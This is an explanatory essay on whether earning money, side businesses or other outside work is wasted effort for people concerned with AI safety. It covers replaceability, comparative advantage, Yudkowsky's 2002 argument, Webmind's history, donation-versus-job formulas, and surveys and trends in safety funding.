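# Is money-making or other outside work wasted effort for people focused on AI safety?

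## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some people think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and that lowering this risk matters more than anything else they could work on. Many of them still spend most of their hours working ordinary jobs, founding companies, trading shares or writing novels. Since the early 2000s, people in and around AI safety, the field that tries to lower the risk, have argued about whether those hours are a loss to the field. Outside work here means any paid or personal project whose immediate purpose is not AI safety.

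Suppose a researcher, an engineer and a novelist share the same worry about AI.

The researcher tests AI models for dangerous abilities during the week and spends her Saturdays on a small software business. The business takes at most one day a week from safety research, and it takes a full day only if she would otherwise have done research on Saturdays and still worked well on a sixth day. The field may gain some money if she donates the profits, and perhaps a researcher who has learned to hire people and finish a product.

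The engineer is twenty-five and plans to work in finance for ten years, then give away most of his savings. This is a delayed form of earning to give, which means choosing a job for its pay in order to donate a large part of it. The possible loss is ten years of safety work, starting now. The size of that loss depends on whether a safety organisation would have hired him and how much better he would have been than the person it hired instead. The gain is a large sum of money in the mid-2030s, if he still wants to give it and there is still something useful to spend it on.

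The novelist writes popular fiction, has never considered a research job and would probably be bad at one. AI safety seems to lose little from her writing novels, unless she could have been explaining AI risk to the public more directly. Her novels might help by making the danger vivid enough that readers take it seriously, and one or two of those readers might go on to work on it. Nobody can predict how much influence the novels will have, and they may have none.

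### Costs, margins and counterfactuals

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or money. If a researcher spends Saturday running a business when the best alternative was finishing an experiment, the opportunity cost is the value of finishing that experiment, however much the business earned that day. Two people can therefore run identical businesses for identical hours and have very different opportunity costs, because their best alternatives differ.

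Marginal value is the good done by one more hour or dollar, given what people are already contributing. A research group gains much more from hiring its first economist than its fourth. Someone can consistently believe that safety work as a whole matters more than anything else and that working one more Saturday would add very little to it.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The standard illustration comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations seems to have saved a hundred lives, but if she had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, and many of those patients would have lived anyway.

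Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job nearly as well. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one more life a week by taking the job. MacAskill used this to argue for lucrative careers, because someone else will fill the charity post if Sophie turns it down, but it is very unlikely that anyone will become a donor in her place if she decides not to.

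The argument is sound but easy to push too far, and 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, came to think it had done so. Replaceability makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but by an unknown amount, and the impact can still be large. The post might stay empty if the best candidate declines it, or the best candidate might be far better than the second. The second candidate, if not hired, may also do good elsewhere, which counts towards the best candidate's impact. 80,000 Hours apologised for presenting the idea too simply and worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations.

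The same discount can apply to donations, although 80,000 Hours described them in 2015 as not replaceable at all, which seems too strong. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Its entry on replaceability extends the test to gifts by asking whether someone else would have filled the charity's funding gap. If the engineer gives $100,000 to a group that a large foundation would otherwise have funded in full, the group is no better off. His gift frees $100,000 of the foundation's money, and its value is the value of whatever the foundation does with that money.

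Opportunity cost and counterfactual impact can also differ, and much of the disagreement over side projects comes from confusing them. Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing a person could have done instead, while counterfactual impact depends on what they would actually have done. If the researcher could have run an experiment on Saturday but would really have watched television, the opportunity cost of running her business is high, yet closing it would do nothing for safety.

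A person has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up least, relative to others, by doing it. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie would produce 7 units of good in outreach and 2 in research, while Dave would produce 4 and 1. If each role has room for one person, Carlie should take outreach and Dave research, which produces 8 units in total instead of the 6 they would produce if they swapped. Dave should do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at both, because he gives up 3 units by moving to research and she would give up 5.

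The same reasoning applies to earning money. Imagine 30 people like Carlie, each of whom can produce 3 units of good in direct work (work on the problem itself) or donate $4 from a paid job, and 30 like Dave, who can produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2 to employ. If all the Daves earn, their $60 employs all the Carlies in direct work, producing 90 units. If 20 of the Carlies earn instead, their $80 employs the remaining 40 people, who produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn, although the Carlies are better at earning. Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt faced a similar choice in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when each was deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money for it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, which was one reason Todd became chief executive.

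All of this assumes that people adjust their choices to one another's. If Dave is going into outreach whatever happens, and there is only one place, Carlie does better to take the research job and produce 2 units than to duplicate his work and produce none. Few people choosing a career know what others will choose. As a rough substitute, 80,000 Hours suggests asking an organisation how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of the applicant's work, and then how good the other candidates are. The engineer could do this in an afternoon, but he should probably not rely too heavily on the answers, since a hiring manager is guessing too.

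### What safety work is and who pays for it

Safety work, or direct work on AI safety, means research, policy, operations or advocacy whose purpose is to lower the risk from advanced AI. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, and look for ways to control them even when nobody can be sure of their goals. Other people draft rules for governments to adopt, campaign for those rules, or handle hiring and accounts so that researchers can focus on research.

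The AI safety field is small. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and about 500 non-technical ones in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 three years earlier. These are probably underestimates. A commenter pointed out, and the analyst agreed, that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety and so misses others, such as academics who do the same work under another name.

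Not all of these people depend on donations. Based on that analysis's staff numbers, roughly 245 of the 1,100 worked at large AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic or in public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which pay their own staff. Universities and start-ups also have income besides donations. But donors pay for much of what the nonprofits do. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

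Few other donors give nearly as much as Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that it donated about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Still, the figures leave little doubt that a handful of donors supply most of the philanthropic money.

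Money matters to this question because companies and governments do not pay for all safety research. The engineer's donation can pay for a researcher's salary or computing time, so an hour he works in finance can in principle fund an hour of safety research by another person.

### What outside work can give back

People who defend outside work claim that it brings money, skills or influence to AI safety. They can donate the money or save it as runway, meaning savings measured by how long a person could live without income. Runway lets someone take safety work that pays badly or not at all. Skills matter because safety organisations need managers and engineers as well as theorists, and a person can learn those trades anywhere. Influence includes having an audience, having a reputation, or knowing people who make decisions. None of these automatically helps AI safety. An engineer has to donate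 the money she earns, a researcher has to use what she learned, and a novelist's readers have to come away with a roughly true belief about AI.

Whether outside work is good for the person doing it is a separate question. The researcher may enjoy her business, the engineer may have parents to support, and the novelist may be unable to imagine doing anything else. These can be excellent reasons to do the work without being contributions to AI safety. It is better to say so openly, because people who love a side project have an obvious motive to conclude that it also helps with AI safety.

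MacAskill's paper ranks careers by what a person has most altruistic reason to do, meaning what they should do in so far as they want to help others. He sets aside what they are obliged to do and what they have most reason to do all things considered. On his account, concern for one's own welfare can give strong reasons for action, and a choice that demands too great a sacrifice may not be a duty, but neither point changes the ranking. The novelist can therefore accept that some other career would do more about AI and keep writing without making a mistake.

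### Second-best and wasted

An hour of outside work is suboptimal for safety if spending it another way would have done more to lower the risk from AI. It is wasted if it yields nothing of value, to safety or to the person. People often argue that outside work is suboptimal and then conclude that it is wasted.

Some invented numbers show how much they differ. Suppose the researcher could do 10 units of good by spending a Saturday on research, or 4 by spending it on the software business and donating the profits. If she would otherwise have done research, safety is 6 units worse off. The business was not the best use of her day, but it wasn't a waste, because it still did 4 units of good. If she would otherwise have rested, safety is 4 units better off. If she spends the profits on a car, safety gets nothing from the business and may have lost a day of research, but she presumably values the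 car. The Saturday is plainly wasted only if the business fails, teaches her nothing and bores her.

Calling a use of time suboptimal is a weak criticism, because only one option can be the best and almost nobody is doing it at any given moment. What matters is how far it falls short. A gap of 6 units every Saturday for ten years might be worth changing a life over, and a gap of half a unit probably isn't. Paying work could also be worse than a waste if it adds to the danger. Replaceability is only a partial defense of such work, because half of a great deal of harm is still a great deal, just as 80,000 Hours argued about good work.

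### Why the answer varies

These gaps differ in size from person to person. Someone going into finance gives up a lot if several safety organisations want to hire them, but little if none would. In the latter case, their donation may be the most useful thing they have to offer.

They also vary from year to year, and recently they have changed quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in 2026 it was on course to pass $1 billion. It expects more philanthropic money to follow, but doesn't know how much or when. One source may be Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Coefficient Giving also holds that the field has more promising projects than people to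 work on them, and that resources are worth more to organisations now than in two years because organisations need time to grow. Its view calls for some caution because it was recruiting when it wrote this, although it was also offering to pay.

If the engineer had drawn up his ten-year plan in 2024, he would have done so when the field's largest donor was committing $168 million a year. Two years later, that donor was committing about six times as much and appealing for people. That is a strong reason to reconsider the plan if a safety organisation would hire him. Even if none would, he still has to consider what his money will add in 2034.

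## The argument that outside work is wasted effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, made an early and unusually blunt case against outside work in January 2002. He was twenty-two and trying to build an AI, though he later became famous for warning that AI could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and his correspondents called their goal the Singularity, a concept that *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post from the same circle, credits to the writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined it as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. His method was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next. People who wanted the Singularity called themselves Singularitarians, and the charter of their mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave their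 aim as bringing it about "as fast as possible".

They were in a hurry because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity. He thought a superhuman intelligence was the best hope of preventing that, and he wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. He also feared that nervous funders on the board would meddle at the last moment and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", built-in rules of conduct like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Many safety researchers today would side with the board in such a dispute.

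Yudkowsky later came to see such a machine as the main danger, but his reasoning about how to spend time doesn't depend on his earlier view. It requires only an urgent goal, a deadline and a shortage of people, and AI safety arguably has all three. However, he was thinking of a single engineering project that might stall if a key programmer left to start a company. AI safety now consists of many separate projects, so most people's absence would slow it much less.

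### Raising money without earning it

In March 1999 Yudkowsky thought the main shortage was money. On the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life, another member had complained that Extropianism wasn't about making money. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that Singularitarianism was, because "we have less money than time and brains". The idea of earning money for the cause was older. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a member recalled that about a decade earlier he had planned a network of schools and businesses whose profits would help create the Singularity.

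Yudkowsky didn't say in 1999 who should earn the money, but by 1 January 2000, when he announced his plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he had decided that other people should earn most of it. He thought no single team could afford to build a seed AI. Singularitarians would write the core software and give it away, and companies would build an industry on top of it, starting with tools that made programming cheaper. The companies would improve the AI for profit, and the project would benefit from their improvements.

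Yudkowsky didn't object to Singularitarians getting rich, and thought many of them would be "more effective in our service if we were filthy rich". He suggested that a company selling technical support could run alongside the nonprofit. He cited Eric Raymond, an advocate of freely shared software, whose 0.3% stake in VA Linux was worth $36 million when the company went public. But he thought the money had to come as a side effect. If Singularitarians diverted their efforts towards making it, he wrote, they would probably fail and be left with nothing.

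He also considered founding a company first and rejected the idea, partly because he put the chance of failure at 90% but mostly because it would take too long. By the time the company went public and the real work could start, he wrote, "the planet will probably have fried". He also thought investors would want to keep the code private, which would leave the project with ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers.

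So he looked for donors, ideally including one rich enough that nobody would have to worry about money again. He estimated that $100,000 to $1 million would support one or two projects with at least two full-time developers, and that $100 million to $1 billion would be enough to reach the Singularity, but he warned that even the order of magnitude might be wrong. He also wanted to pay full-time contributors, because asking volunteers for painful sacrifices uses up their commitment.

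The donors he hoped for were Silicon Valley millionaires, many of whom had made their money by taking the gamble he advised against. His plan was still consistent, since they would have founded their companies anyway, but it depended on other people earning. The advice to avoid earning therefore works best for a small group that can persuade outsiders to give.

Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, started in July 2000. He then added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete, because he now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources and without creating an industry first. This probably helps explain why he sounded much less interested in money two years later.

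### The exchange of January 2002

The 2002 argument began with a question on the Extropians list. In *rambling question on AI*, Reason (2002), a technologist writing under a pseudonym, asked what an AI project could sell within six months, roughly when venture capitalists would expect revenue.

In *Re: rambling question on AI*, the first of four posts with that title, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that a team trying to sell a product that early would have to build a toy, something less than a general intelligence, using different methods, and that most of that effort might be useless afterwards. He added that an investor with voting control would keep asking for something simpler. He said this was one of the largest reasons for making the institute a nonprofit.

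Reason wasn't convinced. He replied that a sideline can't have been all that destructive if it brings in the revenue a project needs to survive. He said five developers with $250,000 could spend four months producing ordinary software that would sell for $500,000, and he didn't see why AI should be so different. An AI team could also hire out its members as consultants, license a single component or write a book, although he doubted that there were many buyers.

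Yudkowsky made the argument in his second post. He quoted the saying that life is what happens while you are making other plans, and concluded that the only protection was to avoid "doing ANYTHING that does not DIRECTLY advance your long-term goal". He estimated that if he had known this at sixteen, he would have done about two more years of Singularity work. He had half a dozen good ideas for companies and wasn't going to pursue any of them.

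He was more afraid of a good product than a bad one, because a profitable product would need constant attention and would soon become the company's focus. He also put the normal failure rate for start-ups at 95%, and gave even a superb idea no better than an even chance. And he thought there might be very little time before the Singularity. When he first became interested in it, he had expected it around 2030. If he still did, he wrote, he might have been more inclined to start a company, because there would have been time to take it public and use the proceeds to fund a foundation, or to try again with a nonprofit if the company failed. He wrote that working directly on the Singularity was "the only thing that got me anywhere in life", and that everything he had done for the sake of practicality had wasted his time.

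Reason thought a fifty percent chance of success was far too generous. He said his time in the San Francisco Bay Area had taught him that the quality of the founders and their product made almost no difference. He was on "potential failure #3" himself, and had seen lazy people do amazingly well while brilliant people with willing investors failed. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, though he thought founders could improve their chances somewhat. He said fifty percent had been a theoretical maximum, and that none of his own ideas reached it. The two disagreed about whether to try, but both thought the attempt would probably fail, and neither offered any data.

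Reason also doubted that the Singularity was as close as Yudkowsky thought, and said nobody should count on it coming that soon. He was right, since 2010 passed without a nanotechnological war or a superhuman AI, and someone who started a company in 2002 would have had time to fail and start another. Yudkowsky could not have known this, and he had written only of a "possible" time crunch, but he was treating an early date as the only one worth planning for.

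In another of the four posts, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He had no objection to selling intermediate products, and the institute could use the revenue, as long as the products were by-products of the main project and not easier projects done in its place. On this view, a programmer could sell a debugging tool she wrote for the seed AI, but she would be taking the detour if she wrote accounting software to pay for the seed AI.

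Another member of the list, Hales (2002), wrote in *RE: rambling question on AI* that he had been unable to avoid that detour in his own attempt to build an AI, and that it was harder with a family to take along. His ideal investor would give him A$300,000 a year for two years, with a defined goal and no promises. He ended by saying that he was returning to "cash cow construction". This is weak support for Yudkowsky, because Hales had no such investor. If he had given up his paid work, he might have had less time for AI, because he would still have had to support his family.

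### Webmind and the attempt to fund AI from the markets

By then Ben Goertzel, a former academic, had already tried the commercial route on a much larger scale. He founded Webmind with five others to build a thinking machine, and the company closed on 2 April 2001. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week later, describes how they had hoped to pay for it. Their first money arrived in early 1998 and would last a few months. In the meantime they planned to use parts of the unfinished AI to predict the financial markets, which seemed easy by comparison. Lisa Pazer, a co-founder who had been a Wall Street analyst, wanted software that could read the news and combine it with the usual number-crunching.

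Goertzel says the predictions were good, but hardly anyone would buy them. Investors had met too many frauds, and too many clever people who wrongly believed they could beat the market. The company turned to software for sorting documents and found a few customers. Most of its money came from investors, including Pazer's family, readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column about the company, and a former derivatives trader who became its chief executive. This money let it grow to about 130 people. Then technology shares collapsed, an overseas media company withdrew from a deal after eight months of negotiation, and part of the next round of funding also fell through.

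Webmind failed, as Yudkowsky and Reason would have predicted, but the product never took over the company. Goertzel drew almost the opposite lesson from theirs. He thought he should have hired better marketers, even if that meant losing some of his scientists, and found a better way to turn the company's research into things it could sell. He also wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, which is closer to Yudkowsky's preference for donors who would leave the researchers alone.

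The story supports Yudkowsky on a different point, his claim that building something to sell would mean doing different work. Webmind's market predictor and document sorter both borrowed pieces of the AI's code, but neither ran on the AI itself. Meanwhile, the engineers rebuilt the AI, and in early 2001 it was still hundreds of times too slow to teach.

Even so, it would be strange to call the whole company a waste from the researchers' point of view. It earned hardly any money, but investors paid for about three years of the research Goertzel most wanted to do, with a far larger staff than the one or two developers Yudkowsky expected his institute to employ at first. The research may not have been worth much. Goertzel believed that the machine was three-quarters finished, but he was not the best judge, since he was writing a week after his company closed, and the work never produced a thinking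 machine.

A few dozen programmers carried on without pay after the closure. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, while others planned to split their time between the AI and a paying job, or to work full-time elsewhere and write code in the evenings and at weekends. Outside jobs allowed many of them to stay on the project.

### The argument in five premises

Nobody in 2002 set the argument out step by step. Applied to AI safety, it goes roughly like this:

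1. Hours spent on outside work come out of safety work.
2. The money earned cannot buy work equal to the work given up.
3. There is no time to earn first.
4. The venture will probably fail.
5. Whatever it gains will not return to safety.

Therefore outside work is wasted.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise. A researcher gives up five years of safety work to start a company. She has a one in twenty chance of making $48 million, which would pay for 480 years of research at $100,000 a year. The people she could hire would do half as much as she would, so this is worth 240 years of her own work. Half of that work would come too late to matter, which leaves 120 years, and she would give away only half of the money, which leaves 60. With a one in twenty chance of success, she can expect to add three years of work to the field, which is less than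 the five she gave up, so she should have stayed.

Changing any one of several premises, while keeping the others, makes founding the company the better choice. If she would have done only two years of useful research in those five years, the field loses two years and gains an expected three. If her hires are as good as she is, the expected gain doubles to six years, which is more than the five she gave up. It also doubles if none of the work comes too late, if her chance of success is one in ten, or if she gives away all the money.

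Any one of the last four premises, if completely true, could make the company wasted effort for safety. If she keeps every dollar, for example, safety gets no money however good her odds were. But each premise is hard to believe in that absolute form, and in the weaker forms that people can defend, the argument needs all five. Even then, the company returns three years of work for the five she puts in, so it is a poor choice for safety but not a wasted one.

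These are averages, and nineteen founders in twenty would have nothing to give. That might be acceptable to a movement with a hundred founders, but a tiny organisation risking its only researcher would have good reason to be more cautious.

Yudkowsky based the first premise on his own life. The time he spent on practical projects probably did come out of Singularity work, which he would otherwise have been doing. His experience is weak evidence about anyone else, and the programmers who stayed with Webmind's AI were in nearly the opposite position. People in AI safety argued about the premise again in 2010, in a dispute over day jobs.

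He gave no argument for the second premise in 2002, and his earlier writing counts against it. In 1999 he wrote that money was what Singularitarians lacked most, and in 2000 he gave rough prices for the work it would buy. The best defense of the premise is that some people are very hard to replace. He apparently thought he was one of them, since he described finding a replacement for himself as one of his lifelong ambitions. If so, money could not easily have bought his own work, but it doesn't follow that money couldn't buy an average programmer's.

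Yudkowsky supported the third premise with a real argument. He gave a deadline, explained why a company would take too long to meet it, and said what would change his mind. The deadline was wrong, but the reasoning was sensible, and someone who expects dangerous AI within three years could use the same reasoning today. The argument should persuade people only as far as they trust the forecast, which is why later writers built timing models that allow for several possible dates.

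He supported the fourth premise with failure rates of 90% and 95%, for which he gave no source, and Reason supported it with his own experience. Webmind's failure is another example. The premise is plausible for start-ups, but it doesn't apply to an engineer earning a salary at a bank, who will almost certainly be paid.

Yudkowsky did argue for the fifth premise, by describing how a successful product could absorb the people who had meant to leave it behind, but he gave no example of this happening. The risk is also mainly to founders who plan to return to the work themselves, because a donor can stay at her company for thirty years and still send money every month. Webmind's history doesn't show whether this happens, because it never had a product successful enough to take over the company.

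## How much safety research a donation can buy

The second premise is that money cannot buy work equal to the work given up. By 2009, Yudkowsky was arguing nearly the opposite. In *Money: The Unit of Caring*, he retold an old economics puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. She could have worked another hour at her firm and donated the pay, which would have hired someone to serve soup for five hours.

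He thought the same was true of nearly every good cause. People who really want something done pay full-time specialists to do it, and a donation represents all the hours the donor worked to earn it. He allowed some exceptions. People who can't get paid for any more hours may as well volunteer them, and a lawyer can usefully volunteer as a lawyer if she sets aside a solid block of time. She can even serve soup if it keeps her motivated, as long as she also donates money. This view is closer to his fundraising plan of 2000 than to his advice of 2002.

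A Wikipedia volunteer commented on the original post of *Money: The Unit of Caring* that its argument didn't suit his project, which needed experts' knowledge more than their money. Another commenter explained that an expert can improve an article in five minutes, but nobody can hire her for five minutes. Some AI safety work is similar. A chip engineer who spends ten minutes correcting a draft policy paper may do more good than she would by donating ten minutes' pay.

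The lawyer is also unusual because she can sell one more hour at her normal rate, which most people on a salary can't do. If a programmer whose salary works out at $100 an hour stays an hour late, her pay that month doesn't change. The extra hour may bring a promotion slightly closer, which might make it worth $40 to her in the long run. If she donates a tenth of her income, charity gets $4. A junior doctor who earns a premium for covering a shift, on the other hand, may make more than her usual rate for the extra hours.

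The soup kitchen example is a poor guide to how a programmer should spend a free evening. It is more useful for choosing a career, because someone who leaves a bank for a safety organisation gives up their whole salary, not just the pay for one extra hour.

### The comparison as a formula

Suppose the engineer in finance gives money away each year as he earns it, instead of saving it for a decade. Let D be his yearly donation and C the full yearly cost of employing a researcher, including tax, office space, computing and some of a manager's time. Let q be the quality of the person his money hires, so that q = 0.5 means someone who does half as much useful research as he would. His donation then adds this many years of research, measured in years of his own work:

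qD / C

If he takes a safety job instead, he does a year of research each year, but the next candidate would have done part of it anyway. Call that part r. By taking the job he adds:

1 − r

In an invented example, he can give $150,000 a year, a researcher costs $250,000 a year and q is 0.5, so his donation adds 0.3 of a year of research. If the next candidate would have done half as well as he would (r = 0.5), he would add 0.5 of a year by taking the job, so he should take it. If the next candidate would have done 80% as well (r = 0.8), he would add only 0.2 of a year and should stay in finance. If he could give $1.5 million a year, his donations would add 3 years of research annually, which is more than he could add by taking the job, however bad the next candidate was.

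The two options are equal when D = C(1 − r)/q. With the same C and q, he must give $250,000 a year to match the job if r is 0.5, but only $100,000 if r is 0.8.

Money can therefore sometimes buy work equal to what the donor would have done himself. A donor whose hires are half as good as he is can make up for it by paying for more of them, unless nobody suitable will take the job at any salary. But most people can't give anything close to $250,000 a year, so their donations often can't buy equal work.

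Also, q and r tend to rise and fall together. If the engineer turns down the job, the organisation hires the next candidate, and his donation helps to pay for the one after that. When there are many excellent applicants, q and r are both high, which favours giving. When there are few, both are low and he should probably take the job.

Comparing a safety job with a donation to safety research avoids most of the hard questions. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that a new graduate's career in safety research was worth about $5.1 million a year in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Hazem, a first-year university student, had to guess the chance of an AI catastrophe, how far research lowers it and how many people it would kill. The post now carries a warning that its 0.75%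 chance of catastrophe came from misquoting forecasters who had said 25%. The engineer needs none of these guesses to choose between a safety job and a safety donation, because they change the value of both in the same proportion. For the same reason, the $5.1 million estimate can't help him choose, although one reader at first thought it could.

### Who would do the job instead

MacAskill put the advantage of giving much higher in his 2014 paper. In his example, a graduate named Sophie can earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Or she can earn $150,000 in another career, live on $50,000, and donate the other $100,000, which would pay for two charity workers. He guessed that half the good she would do at the charity would happen without her, and that as a donor she could pick a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have worked for. Multiplying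 these factors (2 × 2 × 10), he concluded that she would make 40 times as much difference by giving.

Most of this advantage disappears in AI safety. The factor of ten comes from assuming that the donor picks the best charity while the worker joins an ordinary one, but someone who cares about AI can look for a safety job as well as a safety charity. Without that factor, Sophie makes 4 times as much difference by giving as by working. MacAskill also assumed that a charity worker costs $50,000 and is as good as Sophie. If a researcher costs $250,000 and is half as good, she makes only 0.4 times as much difference by giving, so she should take the job. She does have somewhat more choice as a donor, because she can give to any group but can only work for one that hires her.

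Replaceability also looks less important when the other candidates' careers are considered. MacAskill mentioned in a footnote, without elaborating, that replacement can be more complicated than in his example. Todd had already examined this complication, which he called the Iteration Effect, in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). When one person takes a job, the person who would have had it takes another job, displacing a third person, and so on.

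Suppose r is 0.8 and the engineer takes the post. The rejected candidate joins another safety organisation and does 0.8 of a year's research there, in place of someone who would have done 0.6. If that third person leaves the field, the engineer has added 0.4 of a year's research instead of 0.2, which is more than the 0.3 he would add by donating $150,000. If the rejected candidate goes to work at a bank instead, the engineer adds only 0.2 by taking the post, so donating still adds more.

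The same correction applies to donations. If a researcher leaves another safety group for a job funded by the engineer's donation, the field gains only the work she does in the new job minus the work she and her replacement would have done without the donation.

Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, was sceptical in rough notes on earning to give that donors could hire good people cheaply (Christiano 2013). He started from the common observation that a talented young person might earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, apparently enough to employ several researchers for life. He then asked why anyone able to earn that much would work as a researcher for several times less. Perhaps the donor is overestimating his future earnings or underestimating how hard the research is. Good researchers often accept low pay, but usually because they love their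 research, so a donor who wants them on a different project has to offer a job they find just as compelling.

Christiano also thought that people who care about a project do it much better, partly because they work hard in ways managers can't monitor. Two people who are each half as good as one strong hire also need more training and management. A researcher who does two-thirds as much work may be worth much less than two-thirds as much to an employer. These are reasons to expect a low q.

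He suggested that people compare themselves with the marginal hire, the person who would join the project if it paid slightly more. An organisation is funding-constrained if its marginal hire is well suited to the work, so more money would help it most. It is talent-constrained if its marginal hire is a poor substitute or demands very high wages, so it needs more capable people.

Christiano tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work. But he thought earning money to donate could still be the better choice for someone whose skills were no use to the project, or who would take an unpleasant, well-paid job that most people refuse. It could also be better when more people wanted to work on a project than to fund it. Some of them would then have to provide the money, and it should be those who are relatively best at earning it.

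### What employers said a hire was worth

One way to estimate these numbers is to ask employers. In 2017, for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective-altruist organisations how much money would have made up for not having a typical recent hire. The median answer for a junior hire over three years was $250,000, although about a third were above $500,000. Some leaders valued a senior hire at more than $10 million.

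Managers gave much the same answers a year later in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018). They would usually give up more than $1 million in donations to get the right senior hire three years earlier, and several hundred thousand dollars for a junior one.

By the median leader's estimate, a typical junior hire is worth $250,000 over three years, or about $83,000 a year, so the engineer would do more by donating $150,000 a year than by becoming one. A senior hire, at $1 million over the same period, is worth about $333,000 a year, which very few donors could match.

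Many people doubted the figures. One commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* complained of a "talent paradox", in which organisations said they needed talent while many effective altruists couldn't get hired. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), 80,000 Hours also asked why these organisations had together hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year if a junior employee was worth several hundred thousand dollars.

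80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offers four possible explanations. The estimates might be wrong. Some hires might be far more productive than others in the same role. Keeping an employee saves an organisation the cost of a new hiring round. And some organisations might find it easy to raise funds.

The last of these matters most for a would-be donor, because a director who can raise another million dollars with a few phone calls will ask for a great deal of money in exchange for a good employee, even one who isn't extraordinary. Large differences in productivity also make the figures hard to use, because someone deciding whether to apply doesn't know whether they would be an exceptional hire or an ordinary one. 80,000 Hours later decided that discussing which particular skills a problem needed was more useful than talking about "talent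 constraints" in general.

The early surveys also measured only what it would cost to lose a person, while someone choosing a career needs to know how much better they are than the next candidate. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered both, which gives a rough value for r. Organisations valued their first choice over their second at an average of $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They valued making a hire over leaving the post empty at $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. If these last two figures are the full value of the hire, the next candidate would have done about 67% as well in the junior post and 69% as well in the senior one. If the organisations had already subtracted the salary they would pay, r is higher.

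With r at 0.68 and the earlier values of C and q, the engineer breaks even at a donation of $160,000 a year, so donating $150,000 is almost as good as taking the job. This result is fragile because, judging by the totals, only 11 organisations answered the question about money, they were effective-altruist groups and not specifically safety groups, and the values are managers' guesses. The same organisations said they could productively use another $86 million in the next year.

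### From too little money to too few people

The engineer's donation would once have been a noticeable share of spending on AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes an estimate that total spending on the field was about $9 million in 2017. A gift of $150,000 would have been nearly 2% of that. In 2026 it is less than 0.02% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit.

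Money began to look less scarce well before then. *How to turn money into AI safety?* opens with a rumour that donors were willing to spend more on safety but the field lacked something else, perhaps researchers, training, people to vet applications, or research groups to join. In Christiano's terms, the field seemed to be moving from funding-constrained to talent-constrained.

In October 2025, however, its largest donor asked for help. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claimed that it could usually direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal safety grant made by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. It gave four reasons:

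- Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, including some conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Policy groups gain influence from donors who fit their politics or their country. Many grantees also want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so an outside dollar can allow Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar.
- A single dominant donor makes mistakes that others can correct. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical research, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some.
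- The field was still small for the size of the risk. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

Most of these reasons depend on the donor being someone other than Good Ventures, so they could hold even if the field had plenty of money. For example, a policy group that needs right-of-centre donors would still need them if Good Ventures doubled its budget. But the engineer's own gift might not do 2 to 5 times as much good. Coefficient Giving was promoting its advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, and someone giving less would have to find such opportunities himself.

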